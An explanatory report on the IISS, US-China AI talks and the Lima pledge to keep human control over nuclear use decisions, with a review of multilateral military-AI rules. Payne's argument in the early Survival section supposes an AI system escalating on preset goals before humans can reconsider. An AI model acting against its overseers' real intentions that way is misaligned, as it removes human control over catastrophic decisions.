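# The International Institute for Strategic Studies on US–China AI talks and human control of nuclear decisions

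## The institute and the debate on AI in nuclear command before 2023

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), founded in 1958, is a research institute in London that publishes defence data and analysis and runs conferences for ministers and military chiefs. It has no connection with the institute at Peking University that uses the same initials. Since 2023 the United States and China have talked on and off about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and their best-known point of agreement is that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. IISS analysts, contributors to the institute's journal and officials at its forums have commented on these matters. The debate began before the talks, and most of its terms were established by the end of 2022.

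### Who speaks for the IISS

The institute is a registered charity with about 160 staff and offices in London, Washington, Manama, Singapore and Berlin. According to the IISS's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2024), its income in the year to September 2024 was £32.3 million. Conferences and lectures brought in £10.4 million, research £7.1 million and publications £1.5 million. British and foreign governments provided much of this income, paying £8.2 million towards the conferences and £5.8 million towards research. The Japanese government also gave about £6 million to endow a post in the Asia office for a senior fellow in nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament. That gift is the most relevant to this report, because Japan depends on American nuclear protection and has its own stake in how Washington deals with Beijing.

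The institute's trustees say they are committed to full independence. Critics have doubted this, mainly because of the institute's ties to Bahrain, which hosts its annual Manama Dialogue. In Jadaliyya's *The IISS The Myth and Ethics of Think Tank Independence*, investigators from the activist group Bahrain Watch recount finding that a third of the institute's funding came from the Bahraini ruling family. The criticism concerns Gulf politics and has little bearing on nuclear command.

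How far a text represents the institute's view depends on where it appears. *The Military Balance*, an annual assessment of the armed forces of more than 170 countries, comes closest because the staff compile it together as a work of reference. *Strategic Survey*, a yearly review of world affairs, and *Strategic Comments*, a series of short briefings, are also the institute's own products. Online analysis usually carries its author's name. It can fairly be called staff analysis, but other staff may disagree with it.

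*Survival*, the institute's journal, appears six times a year and publishes articles by academics and former officials as well as staff. The articles express their writers' own views. The institute has also held the Shangri-La Dialogue, a defence summit in Singapore, since 2002. The speakers are mostly ministers and commanders, and 32 ministers attended in 2024. A minister's speech there is a statement of national policy, for which the IISS provides the platform. The institute also runs less public meetings, including track 1.5 dialogues, which officials join in a private capacity alongside outside experts, and track 2 dialogues, which include no officials. In 2024 it held track 1.5 talks on nuclear deterrence and doctrine in Islamabad and New Delhi.

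### From warning to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders. Rautenbach points out in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022) that automation has been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades. The newer question concerns machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from data.

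Warning of a missile attack begins with satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and radars then track the missile. AI could help operators tell a launch from a false signal, and do so sooner. But little data from nuclear crises exists to train such a system, and according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), one trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread the signals of a nuclear one.

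Officers then assess whether the warning is genuine, who fired, at what, and why. Software could combine radar tracks with reports of troop movements and alert levels to estimate the enemy's intentions. The Soviet Union tried something similar in the late Cold War, when it fed intelligence into a computer system meant to show whether the United States was gaining the ability to strike first. According to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, the data was often biased and the results reinforced the Kremlin's existing fears.

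The president then consults advisers and commanders, who present options from plans drawn up earlier. AI could revise those plans as events change, rank the options and forecast the enemy's reply to each. Many critics worry most about this step. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* warns that people could keep the final authority to launch while machines do most of the work of judging enemy intentions and narrowing down the possible responses.

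In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A machine used at this step would replace the human decision, whereas at earlier steps it would only influence it. The nearest thing to a precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to transmit a launch order even if an attack had destroyed the leadership. A Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that it was still operational.

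The last stage is transmission, in which crews receive a coded order, check that it is authentic and carry it out. AI could route messages around damaged links or detect an intruder in the network. Automation may also appeal to a government that fears losing control of its own forces. The Modern War Institute described China as keeping warheads apart from missiles, with no sign that Beijing had delegated launch authority in advance, and suggested that AI could appeal to such a state as a way of keeping control at the centre.

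Human control of nuclear weapons means that a person, rather than a machine, decides whether to use them. States differ on what else it covers. A human is "in the loop" if a system needs a person's approval to complete an action, and "on the loop" if the system acts on its own while a person supervises and can intervene. Both terms are clear only when the action is specified. For example, a president who approves a launch is in the loop for the launch, even if software alone assessed the warning that prompted it.

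Decision-support systems could be used at the assessment and consultation steps. They gather, filter or rank information and options for a person who then decides. Such a system can affect nuclear decisions even if it is not part of NC3. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) notes that military AI in non-nuclear roles may change the conditions in which leaders make nuclear decisions, for instance by shortening the time for detecting threats and coordinating a response in a crisis.

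A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting arsenals. Examples include notifications, information exchanges and hotlines. Some measures are unilateral, and the U.S. Department of Defense cites one in its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). It aims its strategic missiles at the open ocean from day to day so that any launched by accident would land in the water.

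### The argument in *Survival*

Kenneth Payne, a lecturer at King's College London, argued in *Artificial Intelligence: A Revolution in Strategic Affairs?* (*Survival*, autumn 2018) that AI may change strategy more deeply than the atomic bomb did.

Payne argues that strategy is psychological, because it involves people under pressure weighing risks and guessing at each other's resolve. In his view, nuclear weapons raised the stakes enormously but did not change this. He is responding to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who had called nuclear weapons truly revolutionary because the losing side in a limited war could still annihilate the winner. Payne accepts that the threat of punishment had become far more potent. But he points to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the decision-makers were frightened and confused and behaved nothing like the players in the game theory of the day.

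He argues that AI departs from this because a machine does not reach decisions as people do. It has no body or upbringing, and injured prestige does not influence its decisions. Once such systems shape strategy, something other than a human mind is doing so for the first time.

Payne warns that this creates a version of the principal–agent problem, the gap between what a person wants and what somebody acting on that person's behalf does. Leaders often find out what they want only after the shooting starts, but a machine has to work from goals set beforehand. A machine instructed to protect a state's credibility might escalate before anyone could reconsider. Payne compares this risk to the automatic trading programs that have caused sudden swings in financial markets. He concludes that the tactical advantages of speed make it "problematic" to keep a person in the loop, or even on the loop.

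Payne called the AI of 2018 narrow and brittle. He expected it to matter first in tactical roles, some of which would have nuclear consequences, and did not predict that governments would hand launch authority to software. His best example is a swarm of underwater robots that wait at ocean chokepoints and detect submarines by small distortions in the earth's magnetic field. Several states rely on missile submarines to be able to retaliate after a first strike. If those submarines became easier to find, these states would have reason to fear a surprise attack and to shorten their own decisions, even with no AI in their command systems. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) still treats threats to second-strike credibility and AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons as risks alongside those within NC3.

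He was also pessimistic about arms control. Nuclear weapons require large industrial facilities that inspectors can monitor. AI has no clear boundary of that kind, and the same methods have civilian and military uses. If he is right, governments are left mainly with promises about how they will act, such as the commitments of 2022.

The most common objection is that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misleading. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, likens AI to the combustion engine or electricity, enabling technologies with widespread uses, rather than to any particular weapon. If so, each application would have to be assessed separately, and a general verdict on AI and nuclear weapons would tell us little. Payne partly concedes this when he writes that AI, unlike a nuclear weapon, is not a discrete category. Noël (2018), writing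 for the French institute Ifri, disputes the claim of novelty and sees military AI as a continuation of the revolution in military affairs that began in the 1990s. Both criticisms weaken the description of AI as a "revolution" more than they weaken the worry about control, which would remain even if AI were an ordinary technology.

The premise about speed is a more damaging weakness, at least for nuclear command. Payne bases it on combat, where the side that hesitates loses, but a state whose forces can survive a first strike can wait. His submarine example shows how a state might lose that ability, but he does not show that this has already happened.

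Analysts also disagree over whether human psychology is worth protecting. Rautenbach hopes machine learning could reduce human error and bias when nuclear risk is greatest, though he warns that its own limitations could raise the risk subtly and without warning. Payne sees the appeal of a machine adviser, which would be free of groupthink and wishful thinking, but he points to the Cuban missile crisis, where he thinks the decision-makers' emotion was not necessarily a weakness. One case cannot settle the question, and his picture of a mind without human habits fits the game-playing programs of 2018 better than later language models, which learn from human writing and pick up some human biases from it.

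*Survival* returned to the subject in 2019 with an article by Mark Fitzpatrick on AI and nuclear command and control. The most heated dispute that year was over an article in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, in which two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that the United States needed its own "dead hand". According to Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019), they reasoned that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI had cut the response time so much that the remedy was a new command system with AI in control of the launch. O'Brien rejected the idea within weeks in *Whither Skynet?* (2019).

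Their conclusion depends on two premises: that the president will not have enough time, and that the United States must fire before the enemy's missiles land. The U.S. Department of Defense disputed both in 2022. It said there would be time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios, and that American forces could absorb a first attack and still respond. In *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, the Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed the second assurance but doubted the first, because the posture as a whole could still leave a president ten minutes between the first warning and the explosions. The two positions are closer than they look, because ten minutes is a deadline only for a president who wants to launch before impact. A government that gave up that option would remove most of the case for automating the decision.

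### The commitments of 2022

Britain, France and the United States each committed in writing to human control of nuclear decisions during 2022. In its defence AI strategy, published in June, the British government promised to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. This promise covered the authority to decide but not the steps leading up to a decision. A month later the three governments went further in a joint working paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, committing to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

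The U.S. Department of Defense repeated the promise in the posture review that October, saying the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Executing" covers the transmission of the order, while "informing" covers the warning, assessment and advice that come before the decision, where AI is most likely to be used. On its face, this is a wider promise than the sentence Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to in Lima two years later, which concerns the decision to use the weapons.

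The review does not define "critical", so the department can decide for itself which actions the commitment to keep a human in the loop covers. The commitment also does not exclude AI, and the review's plans for the next generation of NC3 include "advanced decision support technology". An officer who approves an assessment written by software satisfies the commitment, even if he cannot check the assessment independently.

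China and Russia were not parties to the joint paper. By June 2025, only just over half of the nuclear-armed states had stated explicitly that they intended to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use, according to SIPRI. The Americans could at least draw on long experience of strategic dialogue and crisis management with Russia. The posture review records little progress with China "despite consistent U.S. efforts", and includes an offer to discuss crisis communications, risk reduction and emerging technologies.

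## From Woodside to Lima, 2023–2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits, at Woodside in California in November 2023 and in Lima a year later. At Woodside they agreed to hold talks on AI, and officials from both governments then met in Geneva for the first of these. The Lima summit produced one sentence on nuclear weapons. Each government published its own readout, or summary, of both summits, and the differences between the readouts help to show what each side would accept.

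### Woodside

The presidents agreed at Woodside on 15 November 2023 that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gives the purpose as addressing the risks of advanced AI systems and improving AI safety. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the talks without mentioning risk or safety. It presents AI as an area for cooperation and includes Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were hurting China's interests and stifling its technology.

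The presidents also agreed to reopen military contacts. Senior commanders would communicate again, two regular series of defence and maritime talks would resume, and regional commanders would speak by telephone. According to the Chinese readout, these contacts would resume "on the basis of equality and respect". In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023), Biden described the loss of contact as "how accidents happen". He said he and Xi had also agreed, at Xi's suggestion, that either could telephone the other directly about any concern.

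Neither readout contains a promise about AI and nuclear weapons, although many people had expected one. Four days earlier, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, had cited unnamed sources as saying that the presidents would pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. According to Chatham House's *Biden–Xi meeting* (2023), Secretary of State Antony Blinken had also spoken that week of a shared interest in regulating AI in nuclear command. But there were signs that the newspaper was wrong. As Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* recounts, an American ambassador told reporters before the summit that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI, and nothing suggested that either government would accept a binding restriction.

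Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* gives several reasons for the failure. The two governments had rarely discussed military AI directly. The United States had already promised human control on its own in 2022, so it had nothing new to offer in return for a Chinese promise. Beijing may also have valued the idea less because it came from Washington, a bias known as reactive devaluation. Trust was low, and neither side could easily check what software the other used. These explanations are all inferred, without an account from Beijing.

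Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, gave a more political explanation. He told Breaking Defense that Chinese diplomacy was still focused on countering American efforts to set the standards for military AI, and that Beijing often resists promises of "responsible" conduct because it considers the word politically loaded. Other governments were reluctant too. Washington had dropped a similar nuclear promise from its Political Declaration, a set of non-binding principles for military AI. Two days before the summit, the American official Bonnie Jenkins explained that the promise could have become a "stumbling block" for states that wanted to endorse the rest.

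The American request may have been too broad. *The New York Times*, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, described the issue as barring AI from the command and control systems of both arsenals. Such a ban would have covered not only the launch decision but also software for warning and communications. The United States might not have accepted it either, because it planned to add decision-support software to its next-generation command system.

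### Geneva and the Shangri-La Dialogue

Mid-level officials from the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting ended without a joint statement. Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote a week later that neither side had expected tangible results.

The United States had already made its aim on nuclear weapons public. Earlier that month Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, had urged China and Russia to declare, as the United States, Britain and France had done, that only humans would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes* quotes him as saying that a joint statement by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would be especially welcome. Harjani recommended that later rounds of the AI talks take up the subject,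 which he considered urgent because China's arsenal was growing quickly, from about 410 warheads in 2023 to about 500 in January 2024, though the United States still had far more, at 3,708.

China's main complaint was about trade. In its account of the meeting, Beijing recorded its "stern stance on the US restrictions and pressure" in AI. Harjani took this to mean the export controls that limit Chinese access to advanced chips, which Washington was reportedly thinking of extending to AI models. He doubted that the two governments could discuss AI risk separately from that dispute. Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* cites a report from that May that China had also stopped taking part in the older nuclear arms control talks with the United States.

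The IISS's Shangri-La Dialogue opened on 31 May, less than three weeks after the Geneva meeting. Julia Voo, the institute's senior fellow for cyber power and future conflict, chaired a session on AI, cyber defence and future warfare. IISS (2024) summarised the session without mentioning the Geneva talks or nuclear command. Voo's staff analysis for the event, which the institute published online, was about cyber threats in the region.

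The speakers in the session gave their own organisations' views. General Timothy Haugh, the head of US Cyber Command, promoted the Political Declaration, which 55 countries had endorsed by then. Lieutenant General Ahsan Gulrez of Pakistan raised the human role in operating autonomous weapons and called for international rules on AI. Admiral Rob Bauer, who chaired NATO's military committee, came closest to the nuclear question, expressing concern that armies were adopting new technologies without restriction while conventional and nuclear arms control decayed.

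Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. She also warned that AI was influencing the choice of targets in ways that surpass human cognitive capacity. She was discussing conventional war, but her point also matters for nuclear weapons, because a leader may have full authority over a decision and still be unable to judge the analysis behind it.

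Other sessions focused more on US–China relations. The American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, met his Chinese counterpart, Admiral Dong Jun, in the first such in-person meeting in 18 months. Austin told the audience that dialogue "is not a reward. It is a necessity." Dong repeated China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first and urged countries to reject "technology blockades". Chinese officials had made much the same complaint in Geneva.

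Chung Min Lee, who chairs the institute's advisory council, asked Dong how anyone could trust China when its words and actions were "totally opposite", citing the growth of China's nuclear forces among other examples. Dong's reply, according to the IISS summary, was about maritime security. Lee spoke from the floor, so his question does not commit the institute, but the same doubt applies to any Chinese promise on nuclear command that outsiders cannot check.

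### Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) have almost the same wording on nuclear weapons but differ on AI more generally.

| Subject | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
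|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Both leaders "affirmed" that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both leaders "stressed" that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| AI in general | Address the risks of AI, improve its safety, cooperate internationally and promote "AI for good for all" | Cooperate internationally and promote "AI for good for all" |
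| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No equivalent |

Neither version of the nuclear sentence mentions AI, but both governments placed it in a paragraph about AI, which makes its meaning clear. In the Chinese-language report by Han and Yang, of the state news agency Xinhua, it is the last clause of a sentence on AI governance. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English report, is more explicit and refers to "human control, instead of AI".

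The Chinese readout has no counterpart to the American sentence on military AI. This fits Zhao's observation that Beijing dislikes promises of "responsible" conduct, although a government may leave a point out for other reasons. The nuclear sentence is therefore the only statement on military AI in both governments' accounts.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, declined to explain why the agreement had taken a year. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to endorse a text on the same subject at a summit in Seoul, and asked whether its position had changed. Sullivan replied that the two sides "did not have this agreement at Woodside" and left reporters "to fill in the gaps".

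Most of the obstacles Lawfare had identified remained. The United States was offering nothing new, and trust was low. But the two sides had talked more by then, in Geneva and through the reopened military channels, and each had co-sponsored the other's resolution on AI at the United Nations. The wording was also much narrower than the ban newspapers had described before Woodside. This was probably the more important change, because it avoided the problem of verification. A promise about who makes the decision does not require either government to disclose or give up any of its software.

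### What the sentence covers

The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could detect an attack, assess the enemy's intentions, recommend a response and transmit the order without breaking the promise. The American promise of 2022 also covered the steps that inform and execute a president's decision. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites Lima as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or executing a launch, but the presidents did not agree on anything about execution.

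They did not define "human control" either. According to SIPRI (2026), academics still disagree about what "meaningful human control" requires, even though the American promise is more detailed. The Lima sentence does not specify which human must decide, so a leader could delegate the decision to a general. It is also unclear how the sentence would apply to an automatic retaliation system. A leader who switched one on during a crisis could claim to have made the decision then, even if the system later launched the missiles by itself.

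Conventional weapons are a larger omission. The underwater robots that Payne described in *Survival* would make no nuclear decisions, so the sentence would not apply to them. They could still make a government fear for its submarines and fire its nuclear weapons early. AI could have a similar effect by helping an attacker find mobile missile launchers or break into a command network.

The presidents also did not agree on any means of verification. Inspectors, who can count missiles, would struggle to establish how much a president relies on software. Even if a government let them into its command centre, it could change the programs after they left. It would be more realistic for each government to describe where it uses AI in nuclear command and where it has decided not to.

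### A hypothetical false warning

A government could keep the Lima promise and still start a nuclear war by mistake. The following example is invented, except for the ten minutes between the first warning and the explosions, a figure from the Union of Concerned Scientists.

During a crisis with China, an American satellite detects a burst of heat in the Pacific, and a program classifies it as a missile launch from a submarine. The program detects 99 per cent of real attacks and misclassifies one harmless event in 1,000 as an attack. Because real attacks are rare, even this low error rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. If one event in 100,000 were an attack, only about 1 per cent of alarms would be genuine. If the crisis made an attack a hundred times more likely, the figure would rise to about 50 per cent. In both cases, an officer who thought the alarm was 99 per cent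 certain would greatly overestimate the chance of a real attack.

The officers spend three minutes checking the alarm. They consult a second program, which estimates the enemy's intentions from troop movements and alert levels. They do not know that its data also includes the first alarm, which sharply raises its estimate of the danger, so they treat the result as independent confirmation. Advisers then take two minutes to present the options, which a third program has ranked with immediate launch first. The president has less than five minutes left, because the order also takes time to reach the crews. He asks whether the warning is reliable, hears that two systems agree, and orders a launch, although there has been no attack.

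A person made the decision, so the United States has kept its Lima promise. It may also have kept the wider promise of 2022, because officers approved each assessment before it reached the president. He could have avoided the mistake by waiting to see whether any missile landed. He could also have called Xi, as the two leaders agreed at Woodside, but he would have had little time and might not have believed the answer.

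The example does not prove that AI would make false warnings more common. A program that made fewer mistakes than the present sensors and officers would reduce the danger. But the Lima sentence does not cover the quality of the information a leader receives, so it would apply equally to a good program and a bad one.

### The value of the promise

Critics can argue that the promise was easy to make and empty. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staff member, told Breaking Defense around the time of Woodside that human control of nuclear weapons seemed like "the lowest-hanging fruit". He thought "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to it. Sullivan conceded part of this in Lima, when he said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI.

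The history does not support the claim that the Lima agreement was easy to reach. The United States failed to get the same promise at Woodside, and other governments had been wary of a similar one in the Political Declaration. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* notes that the agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. Beijing may have objected more to American leadership than to the restriction itself, but that objection was still an obstacle.

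The criticism that the sentence is empty is stronger. The sentence is not legally binding, and neither government is known to have given up a system or a plan because of it. But it directly conflicts with proposals such as the American "dead hand" of 2019, in which AI would control the launch. A president who wanted such a system would now have to abandon a public commitment to China as well as an American policy. The sentence also gave Washington a Chinese position to cite. According to MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), China had never made this statement before.

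Sullivan defended the agreement mainly as a simple principle to start from. He thought the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. At the Shangri-La Dialogue that May, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, had argued that the two sides first needed to understand each other and their relationship better. The resulting confidence would give them a basis for working together on problems such as AI. If Beijing shares Cui's view, a small agreement on AI may do little to produce a larger one while relations are poor.

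Sullivan did not predict further steps, and he had no assurance that Donald Trump's incoming administration would honour the agreement. Almost a year after Lima, Mennesson and Harjani (2025) found in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* that both governments were still opaque about AI's role in their nuclear command systems.

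## Multilateral rules and confidence-building measures, 2023 to early 2026

While Washington and Beijing dealt with each other, other governments were trying to write wider rules for military AI. Two of these efforts began in The Hague in February 2023: the Political Declaration, an American text that any government could endorse, and REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Neither created binding law. Each at one stage included a wider promise of human control over nuclear weapons than the Lima sentence, but a later text left it out.

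### The Political Declaration

The State Department issued the first version of its declaration on 16 February 2023, the last day of the summit in The Hague. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve points. In the second, the department asked every state to make the same promise that Britain, France and the United States had made in 2022, to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

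No other government publicly endorsed this version, so Washington negotiated a new one. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, from November 2023, has ten measures and does not mention nuclear weapons. In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, Depp (2024) says they were left out because many signatories thought that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them. He does not name these states, but his account fits Bonnie Jenkins's remark at the time that the promise could become a "stumbling block".

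Depp regards the other changes as minor or as improvements. For example, the November version requires training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine and approve its output without thinking. But it also drops two more passages from the February version. One called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in developing and using military AI, and the other called for discussion of how the principles should apply to arms exports.

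The remaining measures mostly concern good management. States should review the legality of their systems, give each one a defined use, test it throughout its life and be able to shut it down if it behaves in unintended ways. Senior officials should oversee the applications with the most serious consequences. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the measures cover decision-support systems as well as weapons. Steene helped to develop the declaration at the Pentagon, and on his reading the rules on testing and training would apply to missile-warning software even without the nuclear clause.

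Outsiders cannot check whether a state complies. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but Steene and Jenks note that only a state's own defence personnel need to be able to audit its systems.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the text by 1 November 2023. The total rose to 47 later that month (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*) and to 54 by the following March. The State Department then hosted people from 60 countries at a first meeting, which planned three working groups (Akin Gump, 2024, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*). More than half of the endorsers were European, but Japan, Singapore and Libya also joined. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel did not endorse it.

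Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons were hostile to the US declaration from the start. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law, quotes an official of the group Stop Killer Robots, who called the February version of the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

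### The three REAIM summits

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Governments endorsing | 57 | More than 60 | 35 at the close, 45 by July 2026 |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Nuclear weapons | No clause | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use | No clause |

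The Call to Action committed governments to little, which may be why both the United States and China could accept it. Governments promised to continue a global dialogue and invited each other to write national strategies. The hosts had not invited Russia. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa were among the countries that did not endorse the text.

Nearly 100 countries took part in the Seoul summit, according to Fortune (2024). The Blueprint restored word for word the nuclear clause that Washington had removed from its Declaration ten months earlier. More than 60 governments accepted the clause, including Pakistan, Britain, France and the United States, so the fear of legitimising nuclear weapons was not an absolute barrier.

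China refused to endorse the Blueprint, yet Xi agreed to the Lima sentence two months later. Beijing may have disliked the wider reach of the Seoul clause, or it may equally have objected to another part of the document. Even the word "responsible" was open to dispute. Assaad's *Global powers are grappling with ‘responsible’ use of military AI* (2024) points out that researchers disagree on whether it describes the technology or the people who build and use it.

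The third summit, originally planned for September 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, with delegations from 85 countries. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, puts the number of countries endorsing the declaration at 35 on the closing day. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) puts it at 40 on 26 February, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had grown to 45 by July. Britain, France and Pakistan were the only nuclear-armed states on the list.

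The REAIM Pathways to Action was more detailed than its predecessors, but the closest it comes to addressing nuclear command is a general principle that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". An independent commission that the first summit set up had gone much further in September 2025, recommending a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. Harjani and Liu, writing for RSIS, were not surprised that the summit ignored this recommendation, because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explains why there was no treaty better than it explains why there was no nuclear language at all, since four nuclear-armed states, including Pakistan, had endorsed such language in Seoul.

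Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a researcher who advised on the process, said that other countries were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. If she is right, the more precisely a REAIM text describes what armies should do, the fewer governments will sign it.

China sent an arms control official, Li Chijiang, to A Coruña. According to the Chinese readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, he urged states to keep weapons under human control and to let the United Nations play its proper role. The readout does not explain why China withheld its endorsement. Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, offered three reasons: the principles were vague, they could lock in the Western lead, and China needed room to develop its own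 systems. He attributed the American refusal to a similar wish to protect an advantage. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, so his article indicates official thinking but does not state policy.

### The votes at the United Nations

The United States had already begun opposing such texts at the United Nations. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI, which called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 167 states voted for it and five abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it. The United States also opposed that year's resolution on autonomous weapons, having supported the previous one. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration partly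 explains the shift.

A separate resolution, 80/23, addressed the risks of AI in nuclear command. It passed, but RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either voted against it or abstained.

Most nuclear powers have endorsed human control in principle, despite these votes. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements in favour of it from seven, all but Israel and North Korea. Their wording varies. In a white paper of November 2025, China called for humans to bear "the ultimate responsibility" and for weapons to stay under human control. Russia says that human judgment is decisive in its nuclear forces, but it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they lack a clear legal definition. The most likely explanation for the vote is that each government wants to decide for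 itself what its promise means. The Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the main nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to apply or enforce the principle.

### Measures short of a treaty

Confidence-building measures may suit such governments better, because they require less agreement on principle. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank's paper, argues for them on the grounds that all countries have an interest in avoiding an unintended war. The A Coruña text lists several voluntary measures, including joint exercises, visits to research centres and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The channel for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026 is an example of the last. Experts have also proposed more specific measures, which differ greatly in how far one side could check the other's compliance.

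Shared definitions would commit governments to the same meaning of terms such as "autonomous" or "human control", so that a promise in one language matched the promise in another. They would require no verification and reveal little about either side. But definitions are hard to agree on because they determine which weapons a later rule will cover. After more than ten years of UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, states still disagree about whether the word "lethal" belongs in the description. Bruun and colleagues list China and the United States among the few states that insisted on keeping it. Most of the others wanted to remove it, partly because it could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects.

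Under a test notification agreement, the United States and China would tell each other when and where they planned to test autonomous ships, aircraft or missiles, much as Washington and Moscow have long done for ballistic missile launches. Radar and satellites could confirm that a vehicle had kept to the announced time and area, but not what software it carried. An army can also test a warning or planning program inside a data centre with no outward sign. Either government might refuse because repeated notices would help its rival follow a secret programme. The two governments would also have to decide which software updates were important enough to announce.

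**Information on testing standards.** The two armed forces would describe how they test a system, what error rate they tolerate and who approves it for use. Each has reason to want the other's weapons to be reliable, since a malfunction could start a fight. An outside expert could judge whether the published procedure was sound, but not whether anyone followed it. Test results would be more useful but much harder to obtain, because knowing how a system fails helps an adversary defeat it. Washington might hesitate to help China's army build better AI. Beijing might see American standards as another attempt to write the rules, which was Jin's complaint about A Coruña.

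**Rules for uncrewed systems** would set safe distances, signals and rights of way for drones and robot vessels, and set out what should happen if one side damaged or seized the other's. CNAS (2024) sees promise in measures that build on existing safety rules at sea and in the air, and recommends amending existing US–China agreements. It concedes that successful confidence-building measures have been rare. Compliance would be easier to check here than in any other case, because both sides could record an encounter on radar and video. They might still argue about whether a dangerous manoeuvre was ordered or caused by a fault. China objects to American surveillance near its coast and may not want to make it safer. The US Navy would not want to identify underwater vehicles whose value depends on staying hidden, but exempting them would leave out the submarine-hunting robots that worried Payne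 in 2018.

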